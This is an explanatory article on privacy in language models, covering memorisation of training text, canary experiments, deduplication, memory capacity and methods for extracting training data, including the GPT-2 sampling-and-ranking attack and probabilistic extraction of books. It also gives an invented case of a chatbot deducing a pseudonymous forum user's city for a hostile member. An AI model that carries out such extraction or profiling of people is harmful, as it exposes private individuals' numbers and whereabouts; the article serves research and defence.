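# Memorised training data in language-model privacy research, and the risks this focus leaves out

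## Two ways a language model can expose personal information

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Software that repeats this step can write an email, answer a question or hold a conversation. Developers build these models from very large collections of text, most of it copied from the web, which contains people's names, addresses, quarrels, illnesses and telephone numbers. Research on language-model privacy asks how facts about people can reach someone who should not have them. For about a decade, the largest branch of that research has studied how models reproduce pieces of their training text. But a model can also expose people whose words were not in its training data, because it can draw conclusions from any text someone gives it.

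### How a model produces text

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words. A telephone number usually becomes several tokens.

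For any string of tokens, the model returns each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. The textbook uses the example "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary reduced to four words to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. It calculates these probabilities with a neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations. The network's weights are the numbers inside it that determine the result, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion of them.

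Training sets the weights. A training program feeds the model running text and, at every position, compares the model's probabilities with the token that really does come next. The penalty at that position, which researchers call the loss, is

loss = −log p(actual next token).

If the text continues with "all", the loss in the example is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and moves on to the next batch of text. Large models process trillions of tokens this way.

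The loss is calculated in the same way for all kinds of content. A model lowers it by giving "Virginia Woolf" a high probability after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", and also by giving the right phone number a high probability after a plumber's name. Developers try to filter out such personal details before training, but Jurafsky and Martin note that web collections contain phone numbers and email addresses and that the filters do not always catch them.

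Ordinary use does not change a model's weights after training. When a user types a prompt, the model computes its probabilities from the context, which consists of the prompt, earlier messages, saved memories and any documents the software has retrieved. A personal fact in an answer may therefore come from the weights, the context or both, and much of the disagreement about privacy concerns which source is responsible.

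To get the probability of a whole continuation, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place:

p(t₁ … tₙ | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

If we treat each digit of a ten-digit telephone number as one token for simplicity, a model with no information about the number would give each correct digit a probability of about 0.1, and the whole number a probability of one in ten billion. If training raises the probability of each correct digit to 0.9, the probability of the whole number rises to about 0.35. This difference is the observable sign of memorisation, and researchers can measure it without generating any text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single pass of the model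 over a known text is enough to compute the probability of the exact continuation.

Systems choose each token from the model's probabilities in two main ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt to the same model always gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "all" would follow "So long and thanks for" about 44% of the time and "that" about 8%. Jurafsky and Martin report that practical systems mostly sample, since greedy text is dull and repetitive. Lowering the temperature setting makes sampling favour the most probable tokens more strongly. Reducing it from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 44% to 59%, and at 0.1 the probability is about 95%, which is nearly greedy.

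The choice between sampling and greedy decoding matters more for privacy than it may seem, because greedy decoding can miss a number that sampling would reveal. Under sampling, a number with a probability of 0.35 will come out about one time in three. Greedy decoding will either always produce the number or never produce it. Suppose the correct first digit has a probability of 0.45, a wrong digit has 0.5, and every later correct digit has 0.9 as before. Greedy decoding will always choose the wrong first digit, but a user of a system that samples would get the correct number in about one of six tries.

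### Base models and chatbots

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. It continues text and has no particular tendency to answer requests. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced a reasonable continuation of the text, which was another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

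Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by training it further, which adjusts its existing weights. They first train it on large sets of instructions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. More recently, they have added problems whose answers a program can check. Some of the training examples are refusals, including refusals to help find somebody's social security number.

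A commercial chatbot also has other software around the model, such as standing instructions placed before the user's text and filters on inputs and outputs. In *The Files are in the Computer*, a paper written for lawyers, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) insist on distinguishing the model from this larger system. A filter can stop a passage from reaching the user while the passage remains in the model's weights. A chatbot's refusal to give out a telephone number is therefore weak evidence that the number is not in the weights.

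### A telephone number and a home city

Both of the following cases are invented.

Marta Lindqvist sings in an amateur choir. In 2017 the choir's web page gave her mobile number for ticket enquiries, and a few listings sites copied the notice. Some years later a company trained a language model on those pages, along with billions of others. When a stranger types "For tickets, ring Marta Lindqvist on", the model completes the sentence with her correct number.

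The second person posts on a cookery forum under the name "saltmarsh". Over several months, saltmarsh mentions a chip shop where the staff ask "salt and sauce?", being startled by the gun that goes off at one o'clock, and a barbecue ruined by the haar, a cold sea fog. No post names a city, and all of them are newer than the chatbot's training data. Another forum member, who has fallen out with saltmarsh, pastes the posts into the chatbot and asks where the writer lives. The chatbot correctly answers Edinburgh, where a gun fires from the castle at one o'clock on most days and chip shops offer a thin brown sauce.

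| | Marta's number | Saltmarsh's city |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed? | Marta, who may never have used a language model | Saltmarsh, who may never have used one either |
| Who learns the fact? | Anyone who types a suitable opening, on purpose or by accident | The forum member who pasted the posts and asked |
| Where was the fact? | In the weights, where training put it | Nowhere in finished form: the clues were in the context and the general knowledge was in the weights |
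| Would removing the person's text from the training data have helped? | Yes, if every copy had gone before training | No, since the posts were never in it |

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) describe the model as a data store in the first kind of case and as an inference engine in the second. Their paper, *Position*, sorts privacy incidents by who is exposed and who sees the data.

The "yes" in the last row needs some qualification, for two reasons. First, if Marta gets the choir to take the page down after training, the model's weights stay the same, so the developer can only retrain the model, alter it, or filter its output. Second, text about a person is often written by someone else. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a conversation in which Alice tells Bob something private. Deleting all of Alice's messages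 leaves Bob's reply, which repeats the information. Deleting the entire conversation leaves a separate one, without Alice, in which Bob passes the information on. Marta probably did not write the choir's web page, and she certainly did not write the copies. Even so, in her case the developer can look for a particular string of digits in a finite collection of text that it holds.

There is no such string in saltmarsh's case. To prevent the answer by editing the training data, a developer would have to remove the guidebooks and encyclopedia entries that mention Edinburgh's gun, its chip shops and its weather. All of that is public and useful, and none of it mentions saltmarsh. It could help instead if saltmarsh posted less revealing details, if someone rewrote the posts before others saw them, or if the chatbot declined the question. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023)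 makes the general point that memorisation threatens only what is in the training data, whereas inference can expose personal information from any text given to a model.

The cases also differ in how a researcher would check them. A program can check whether the number the model gives for Marta matches the training text, and it can repeat that comparison millions of times. To score the answer about saltmarsh, a researcher has to find out where saltmarsh lives from a source other than the model and, very likely, other than the posts. The researcher also has to make sure that neither the posts nor a profile with the city in it was in the training data, because then the model might just be reproducing text. A wrong answer can do harm in either case, since a wrong number sends calls to a stranger and a wrong city could send an angry forum member after the wrong person.

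### The terms of art

*Memorisation* is the encoding of a specific training text in a model's weights, so that the model gives that text an unusually high probability. Cooper and Grimmelmann give lawyers a stricter definition, under which a model has memorised a piece of training data if one can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it. On either definition, memorisation happens during training, so Marta's number was in the weights before the stranger typed anything.

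*Extraction* means getting a model to output memorised training text by prompting it. Cooper and Grimmelmann use the word only for deliberate attempts, and call any output of a near-exact copy "regurgitation", whatever the user intended. The standard test is *discoverable extraction*, in which a researcher gives the model the start of a known training text and checks whether it produces the rest. According to Cooper and colleagues, tests commonly prompt the model with 50 tokens, use greedy decoding, and require the next 50 tokens to match the training text exactly.

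*Membership inference* means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The result is only yes or no, but a yes can itself be sensitive. Brown and colleagues point out that if a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was among them reveals that person's diagnosis.

*Attribute inference* is deducing an unstated fact about a person, such as home city or age, from other information about them, as the chatbot did with saltmarsh. The phrase also has an older use. *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of privacy attacks, defines attribute inference attacks as attempts to deduce sensitive aspects of the training data. This is related to Marta's problem but distinct from it. Mireshghallah and Li therefore classify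 the "attribute inference attack" as leakage of training data, and put the profiling of people from text shown to the model in a separate category.

Marta gave out her number so that people could buy tickets, and saltmarsh was talking to other cooks. Under contextual integrity, the view that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared, each disclosure could reasonably be seen as a breach. Yet researchers have given far more attention to cases like Marta's. Mireshghallah and Li, who counted a decade of conference papers by topic, argue that work on memorisation has drawn attention away from more pressing risks. We still need to explain why research took this direction and what it left out, which includes inferences like the one about saltmarsh, the unmasking of people behind pseudonyms, and leaks of what users tell an assistant.

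## How training text comes to be stored in a model

Marta Lindqvist's number appeared on the choir's page and on a few listings sites that copied it. The model probably would not have stored it from the choir's page alone, unless that page was repeated many times in training or the training set was very small. Researchers first showed this in experiments with secrets they had made up.

### Planted secrets and exposure

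A real phone number is hard to experiment on, because a researcher rarely knows how many copies the training data contain or what probability the model would have assigned to the number without them. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, avoided this problem by planting invented secrets, called canaries, in the training data. The researcher chooses a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, draws the digits at random, inserts the sentence a chosen number of times and trains the model as usual. Nothing else in the data can help the model predict the digits, so if it assigns the planted number a higher probability than other numbers that could have been drawn, the planted copies must be the cause.

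To measure the preference, one sorts all possible secrets by the probability the model gives them and notes the rank of the true one. Then

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

A nine-digit secret has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the true secret ranks first, the second term is log₂ 1 = 0, so the exposure is about 30 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000 it is about 20 bits, and halfway down the list it is 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses that someone working down the list would need.

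In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues planted the number 281265017 in 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a network of about 600,000 weights on the text. Of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, the model gave the planted one the highest probability. The next most probable number differed in one digit and was about a fifteenth as likely. Greedy decoding would still have missed the secret, because the model's most probable first digit was 0. A search that always extended the most probable partial number found a planted secret of this kind after about 100,000 queries.

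Neither overtraining nor spare capacity explained the memorisation. Overtraining means training for so long that predictions on new text get worse, but exposure had already reached 3 after a single pass through the data. In another run, exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when the loss on unseen text was lowest. The canary also still ranked first after the researchers rounded the network's weights to 8 bits each, which left too little room to copy all the training text (about 600 kilobytes of weights against 1.7 megabytes of compressed text).

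These networks were small and of an older design than today's chatbots. The largest test was on Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on about a billion sequences. A canary inserted once had negligible exposure. One inserted 10,000 times had an exposure of only 10, which made it about a thousand times more likely than a random alternative but was far too low for the search to extract it. Models evidently memorise a secret less strongly when the training collection is larger. *Hubble* (2025) describes a set of models built to test this dilution directly. They have 1 or 8 billion weights and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with or without planted text.

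### Repetition

Web text contains many repeated passages, even after some duplicates have been removed. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word passage about wedding decoration appeared 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages whose makers had already removed repeated paragraphs. About 7% of C4's tokens were in stretches of at least 50 tokens that appeared more than once in the collection. When a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on C4 generated text without a prompt, more than 1% of its tokens came from memorised passages.

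Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often each 100-character string occurred in the training data and how often models produced it. Models produced a string with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a string with one, so output grew roughly with the cube of the number of copies over that range. They hardly ever produced strings that occurred only once. Doubling the number of training passes over the whole data set about tripled the output at every level of repetition.

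On that curve, four listings sites that copied the choir's notice word for word would make the model about a hundred times more likely to reproduce it. Sites that reworded the notice would not count as copies in this study, even if they all gave the same number. Whether they should count depends partly on the definition of memorisation, and *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) reports that the field has no universally accepted one. Some researchers require the exact wording, and others count any output that connects the person with the number.

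*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that models memorised structurally complex passages less often than simpler ones when the training data held few copies of each, but that this difference nearly disappeared when there were very many copies.

### Model size and prompt length

The standard measurements of how model size affects memorisation come from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They tested four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion weights, all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public text collection. They ran the discoverable-extraction test on each sampled passage, using all but its last 50 tokens as the prompt. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages extracted by 19 percentage points.

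Larger models are also better at predicting text in general, so they might have completed some of these passages without having memorised them. As a control, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly things like number sequences and common phrases.

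Prompt length also had a large effect. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of prompt and 65% when given 450. A longer prompt brings out text that the model had already stored but that a shorter prompt leaves hidden. This helps Marta, since a stranger who types six words is far from having 450 tokens of the original page.

These percentages describe a sample that the researchers deliberately filled with repeated text. When they drew passages at random from the Pile and prompted the models with 950 tokens, the largest model completed 7%, the smallest 4%, and GPT-2 about 2%. Larger models also don't always memorise more than smaller ones from other model families. Meta's OPT, with 66 billion weights, memorised a smaller fraction of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and used a different mixture of text, and Carlini,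 Lee and colleagues could not tell which of the two explained the result. The effect of repetition was less regular in T5, Google's family of models trained to fill in gaps. T5 memorised passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196, apparently because the first group consisted mostly of blank space.

Larger models can store more, as one would expect, but it is less clear why they need fewer repetitions. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found the same effect in models trained on random strings of zeros and ones, so a better grasp of language cannot be the whole explanation. Halfway through training, they replaced all the strings with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time, so the models had, in effect, got better at memorising. After the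 switch, the largest single-layer model memorised some strings after seeing them only once.

The same experiment suggests where the strings are stored. A transformer, the design behind current language models, alternates attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. After training on the second set of strings, the models could no longer recall the first. When the researchers restored the old feed-forward weights but kept the new attention weights, recall of the first set rose above chance again. They conclude that the attention layers learn a reusable way of identifying any string, while the feed-forward layers store the specific strings.

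### Fine-tuning on small data sets

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller collection such as their own customer correspondence. The model can then memorise a text from only a handful of copies. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a model with 20 billion weights to classify bank customers' queries. Among the 10,003 training examples they planted canaries, which were invented customers, each with a four-digit reference code. There are 10,000 possible codes, so exposure cannot exceed 13.3. The median exposure reached that maximum when each canary appeared 16 times.

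Those 16 copies made up 0.16% of the examples. In the Smart Compose test, 10,000 copies made up about 0.001% of the sequences and gave an exposure of 10. The contrast fits the common view that models memorise more readily in fine-tuning than in pretraining, the long first stage on general text. This evidence is indirect because the two tests used different kinds of model and different secrets. A direct comparison would plant the same canary in both stages of one model's training.

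The number of copies explained only part of the result. When Schwarzschild and colleagues moved eight copies from the first fifth of training to the last fifth, median exposure in a smaller model rose from 3.26 to 6.80. In the banking model, early copies led to higher exposure than late ones when the training program made smaller changes to the weights towards the end, as is common. Exposure also depended on how many copies the other canaries had. Median exposure for a canary with four copies was 3.36 when all the canaries had four, and it reached the maximum when some of the others had more.

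Whether the customer's message already contained the code had the largest effect. If it did, the model learned to copy the code into its answer, and median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 copies. If the researchers blanked out the code in the message but left it in the answer, the model could not copy it and instead learned which code belonged to which customer. A company whose support staff repeat account numbers that customers have just typed may therefore run less risk than one whose staff look the numbers up.

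How much a model memorises also depends on the training method. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Training on written answers stored 92% of the information in planted two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers among those the model produces, stored none of the information, because the model rarely or never produced a secret by chance and there was little or nothing to reward.

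### Why accurate learning may require memorisation

All this makes memorisation look like a defect that a better training method would remove. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that with some kinds of data it is the price of accuracy. The argument concerns classifiers, programs that attach a label to an input, such as "bird" to a photograph. For a training set S and one example i in it, Feldman defines

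mem(i) = Pr[correct on i after training on S] − Pr[correct on i after training on S without i].

A classifier has memorised the label if this difference is large, say above 0.5. It labels the example correctly but could not have inferred the label from the rest of the data.

Feldman assumes that each class is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles, and that their frequencies have a long tail, with a few common subpopulations and many rare ones. The learner does not know these frequencies in advance. It cannot infer the label of a rare subpopulation from the others, but a single example improves its answers on the rest of that subpopulation.

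Suppose that a subpopulation appears exactly once in a training set of n examples. It may make up about 1/n of all data, in which case more of it will appear and memorising the example improves accuracy. Or it may be so rare that memorising it gains almost nothing. One example is not enough to distinguish these cases. If the learner ignores all such examples, it loses the useful ones, which in a long-tailed distribution account for a good part of future cases. The most accurate policy is therefore to memorise them all, including those too rare to help.

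Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 possible items, 50,000 training examples and frequencies that follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones of their kind. Each of these that a learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of training examples. With ten classes, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that fits none of these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

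It is doubtful that this justifies a language model reciting Marta's number. If the next token is treated as the label, a rare place name may behave much like a rare bird. But the model can't use her number to predict anyone else's, so remembering it helps only if the same number comes up again. The theorem also concerns labels, not passages, so a model could satisfy it by storing a fact without its wording.

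The evidence on language is encouraging but limited. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts those results as support but says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to more typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of them.

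### How many bits a model can hold

Whatever a model memorises has to fit in its weights. To measure the limit, one has to separate two reasons why a model might predict a sentence well: it has stored the sentence, or it has learned English. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed the second reason by training models on random tokens. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, drawn with equal chance from 2,048 possibilities. A token then carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a sequence 704, and no sequence helps to predict another. A program that knows nothing about a sequence needs 704 bits to write it down, while one that can consult a model giving it probability p needs only −log₂ p. So

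bits memorised = 704 + log₂ p.

The result is 704 if the model has stored the sequence perfectly (p = 1) and 0 if it has stored nothing (p = 2⁻⁷⁰⁴).

The researchers added this up over all the sequences and repeated the experiment with larger and larger sets. The total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, in models with 100,000 to 20 million weights. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. Models trained on real text also filled their capacity first, and as the data grew beyond it, they stored less of each passage and began to predict unseen text better. When trained on the largest sets, which contained no duplicates, models completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen.

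At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights could hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. A trillion tokens of training text take up about 2.5 terabytes, if 50 tokens average 127 characters as they do in the Pile. That is more than 5,000 times what the model could hold, but it doesn't follow that the model can memorise almost nothing.

The largest GPT-Neo model is a counterexample to this. By the same rule, its 6 billion weights could hold 2.7 gigabytes, yet Carlini, Lee and colleagues estimated that the model could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile, or over 8 gigabytes of text. The two figures are compatible because a byte of text usually contains much less than a byte of new information. Predictable text takes few bits to store, and a licence notice that occurs a thousand times is counted a thousand times in the 8 gigabytes but needs to be stored only once.

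An average over the whole training set is also a poor guide to how much a model stores of the texts that matter for privacy. Ten random digits contain 33 bits, so 450 megabytes could hold about 100 million phone numbers, without the associated names.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. The weights must also hold grammar, general knowledge and everything else the model can do, and *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that this leaves room for orders of magnitude fewer random facts than the number of weights suggests. Morris and colleagues also trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, which is enough to show every sequence in a set of a million about 2,000 times, and little text on the web is repeated that often.

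Later measurements confirm that repetition matters. Tan and colleagues repeated the random-token test and got 3.95 bits per weight when they trained a whole model, and 2.0 to 3.4 for LoRA adapters. Stopping after a sixteenth of the training lowered the results by 14 to 34%. Nguyen and colleagues found only 0.5 to 1 bit, but the rarest strings appeared only about 40 times in the training of their 12-layer models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports 0.785 bits for small models that had to learn random answers to short problems.

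| Study | What the models memorised | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences of 64 tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | The same kind of sequences, in whole models and in adapters | 3.95 and 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random strings of 100 bits, some far more frequent than others | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers to short problems | 0.785 |

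By the table's estimates, a model with a billion weights can store between about 60 and 500 megabytes. Song and Ye also found that a model takes longer to memorise text that fills more of its capacity. By their formula, it needs about 37 passes over text that fills a tenth of its capacity and about 3,100 over text that fills half. This gives a second reason why larger models memorise faster, since the same text fills a smaller share of their capacity.

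In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that a model's capacity grows in proportion to its size. They trained small models on invented facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", repeating each up to 40,000 times. The width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a slightly wider model could hold many more. They attribute the less favourable results of earlier work to short training and poorly tuned settings. But their count of weights excludes the table that holds a row of numbers for each token, and this table grew with the facts because each new person or place was a new token. When the table is included, the total number of weights grows at least as fast as the number of facts, so the limit on how much each weight can store still holds.

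## Extracting training text from open models

A model's capacity limits how much it can memorise, but researchers can't tell from it which passages are in the weights. To find those, they try to extract the text. This is easiest with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers can read the probability of every token, run the model as often as their hardware allows, and see its output unfiltered.

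### Sampling GPT-2 and sorting the output

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) argued that a model's average loss on its training data cannot rule out memorisation, because the model could treat nearly all of that text like new text and still have memorised some hundreds of passages. The prevailing view at the time was that large language models memorised very little. Researchers associated memorisation with overtraining, and OpenAI's GPT-2 showed hardly any sign of overtraining. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, and its average loss on the training data was only about 10% lower than on new text.

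They looked for such passages without seeing the training data, which OpenAI had never published. They had GPT-2 generate 200,000 texts of 256 tokens each, starting from nothing but the marker that opens a document, and sorted them by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicted the text about as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. In the earlier example of a ten-digit telephone number, memorisation lowers the perplexity from 10 to about 1.1. Memorised text should therefore appear at the low-perplexity end of the list.

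Selecting the GPT-2 outputs with the lowest perplexity found memorised text, but most of it was of little interest. It included the full text of the MIT licence, a software licence that occurs thousands of times in the training data, and several hundred copies of one streaming site's user guidelines. Outputs that kept repeating the same sentence also had low perplexity, although GPT-2 had not memorised them.

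Carlini and colleagues then changed both parts of the attack. To get more varied samples, they set the temperature to 10 at the start of each text and lowered it to 1 over the first 20 tokens, so that the model began with unusual text but could continue a memorised passage once it had started one. For another 200,000 samples, they prompted the model with the first 5 to 10 tokens of text from the web.

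"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" filtered out common and repetitive text by comparing GPT-2's perplexity on each sample with a second estimate of how predictable the sample was. One such estimate came from smaller GPT-2 models. If the large model predicts a string well and a smaller one predicts it badly, the large model has probably memorised it. The MIT licence doesn't stand out in this comparison because the smaller models also give it a high probability. The compression program zlib can take the smaller model's place, since it compresses repetitive text to a very small size. The other two measures were the change in perplexity after converting the text to lower case and the lowest perplexity in any stretch of 50 tokens, which picks out a memorised passage inside otherwise ordinary text.

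Combining three sampling methods with six signs produced 18 ranked lists. The researchers drew 100 samples from the top 1,000 of each list and searched the web for matches. OpenAI also compared all 1,800 candidates with the training data. They confirmed 604 distinct memorised passages, about a third of the candidates. The table gives the number confirmed per 100 candidates.

| Sign used for ranking | No prompt | No prompt, high starting temperature | Prompt from the web |
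|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with the small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with the medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Compared with lower-case text | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Lowest in any 50 tokens | 33 | 28 | 58 |

The zlib comparison had the best scores, but it mostly turned up common text such as news headlines and licences. It found only one random-looking string of the kind used as an identifier, while the comparisons with the small and medium models found 13 and 10. A phone number or password is more like those strings than like a headline, so someone looking for secrets might do better with the lower-scoring comparisons. Most of the 604 passages were news, log files, licences, lists and forum posts, though some contained the names and contact details of private people.

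Some of the extracted strings occurred in only one document, but a single web page can repeat a string many times, and GPT-2 went through its training data about 12 times. These extractions therefore may not conflict with the finding of Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel that models hardly ever produce strings that occur once.

The figure of 604 is a minimum, because only 1,800 candidates from 600,000 samples were checked by hand. Nobody can work out from it what share of its training data GPT-2 had memorised. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) later showed that the total can be far higher, since existing techniques could extract gigabytes of training data from models such as Pythia, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and Falcon. But all these attacks collect whatever training text the model happens to produce, so a stranger who wanted Marta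 Lindqvist's number in particular would need a great deal of luck.

### Starting from the training data

Discoverable extraction starts from known training text instead. Researchers prompt the model with the start of a passage, usually 50 tokens, and check whether it produces the next 50. Because they choose the passages, the result is a rate that they can compare across models. The method requires access to the training data, which a model's developer already has. Discoverable extraction is the standard measure of memorisation in many of the reports that companies publish with new models, according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025).

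The length of the ending matters because a capable model can guess a short one without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, completed 10-token endings from Wikipedia text it had not been trained on about 24% as often as endings it had been trained on.

Google's reports on its Gemma models vary in how much they disclose about memorisation. In 2025, Google tested Gemma 3 on passages spread evenly over its sources of training data, counting both exact matches and approximate ones, in which the ending differed from the original by up to 10%. Gemma 3 memorised much less than earlier Gemma and Gemini models, and approximate matches were roughly 24 times as common as exact ones. VaultGemma, which Google trained under a mathematical limit on the influence of any one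 record, produced no matches of either kind. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no memorisation rate and mentions only that the company filtered the training data to reduce, among other things, the risk of "recitation".

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports more recent rates for models whose training data are public. The test used 1,000 prompts per model and sampled ten continuations for each prompt. Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, reproduced the true next 50 tokens in 2.15% of its continuations, and OLMo 3 did so in 1.28%.

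Comma's successes came from very few passages. Only 3.1% of prompts succeeded at least once in ten tries, and those succeeded seven times on average. If every prompt had had the same 2.15% chance on each try, about one in five would have succeeded at least once. Repetition explains much of this concentration. Comma reproduced passages that occurred once in its training data 0.9% of the time and passages with ten or more copies 48.5% of the time. The second group contained only 26 passages but produced about three fifths of all the successes. High repetition does not always lead to high reproduction rates, however, since OLMo 3 reproduced passages with ten or more copies only 2.8% of the time.

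A model may have memorised a passage even if the test fails to extract it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) states this as a general limit of extraction, which can provide evidence of memorisation but not of its absence. Some extractions fail because greedy decoding can miss text that sampling would reveal.

### Counting the tries

Hayes and colleagues got round this problem by replacing the yes-or-no result with a probability. Let p be the probability that one sampled continuation matches the training text exactly. The probability that n independent tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

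probability of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Turned around, as Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, write it out, the formula gives the number of tries needed to succeed with a chosen probability P:

n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − p).

If a model has a probability p = 0.001 of producing a passage on each try, the chance of seeing the passage at least once is about 9.5% after 100 tries and 63% after 1,000. Reaching 95% takes log 0.05 / log 0.999, or about 3,000 tries. The researcher can instead compute p in a single pass, without sampling.

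A probability of 0.001 is very high for an exact run of 50 tokens. To reach it, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 0.87 on average (the geometric mean), which leaves about 0.13 for the tens of thousands of other tokens in its vocabulary. In their work on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.001. On 10,000 Wikipedia passages, greedy decoding extracted 0.61% from OLMo 2 32B and this probabilistic test found 1.42%, so greedy decoding missed more than half of the passages that the probabilistic test found.

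The probability also distinguishes cases that a yes-or-no test would treat alike. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues prompt models with the first half of the sentence in *The Great Gatsby* about the "careless people" who smashed things up. Llama 1 30B produces the exact second half about 35% of the time, so one can expect to see it within three tries. With Microsoft's Phi 4, the expected number of tries is more than 62. Both models have memorised the sentence, but a user is far more likely to come across it when using Llama.

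For personal information, a low p is less alarming than the formula suggests. Suppose that Marta's number has a probability of 0.001. A researcher who already has the number can quickly measure this. A stranger without it would get about three correct answers in 3,000 tries and would have to pick them out from the wrong ones. If the wrong answers were all different, the repeated number would stand out, but if the model produced a few wrong numbers more often, the stranger would probably ring one of those. Cooper and colleagues similarly caution that extracting text from a book, even if it takes thousands of runs, is good evidence of memorisation but no evidence that an ordinary user will ever see the text.

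### Whole books

The probabilistic test takes little enough compute to run on every part of a long text. Cooper and colleagues applied it to 50 books and 17 open models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that is part of the Pile and that Meta has acknowledged using to train its first Llama models. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book in small steps. At each position, they prompted the model with the first 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. They could then calculate how much of the book was covered by 50-token continuations with at least a given probability.

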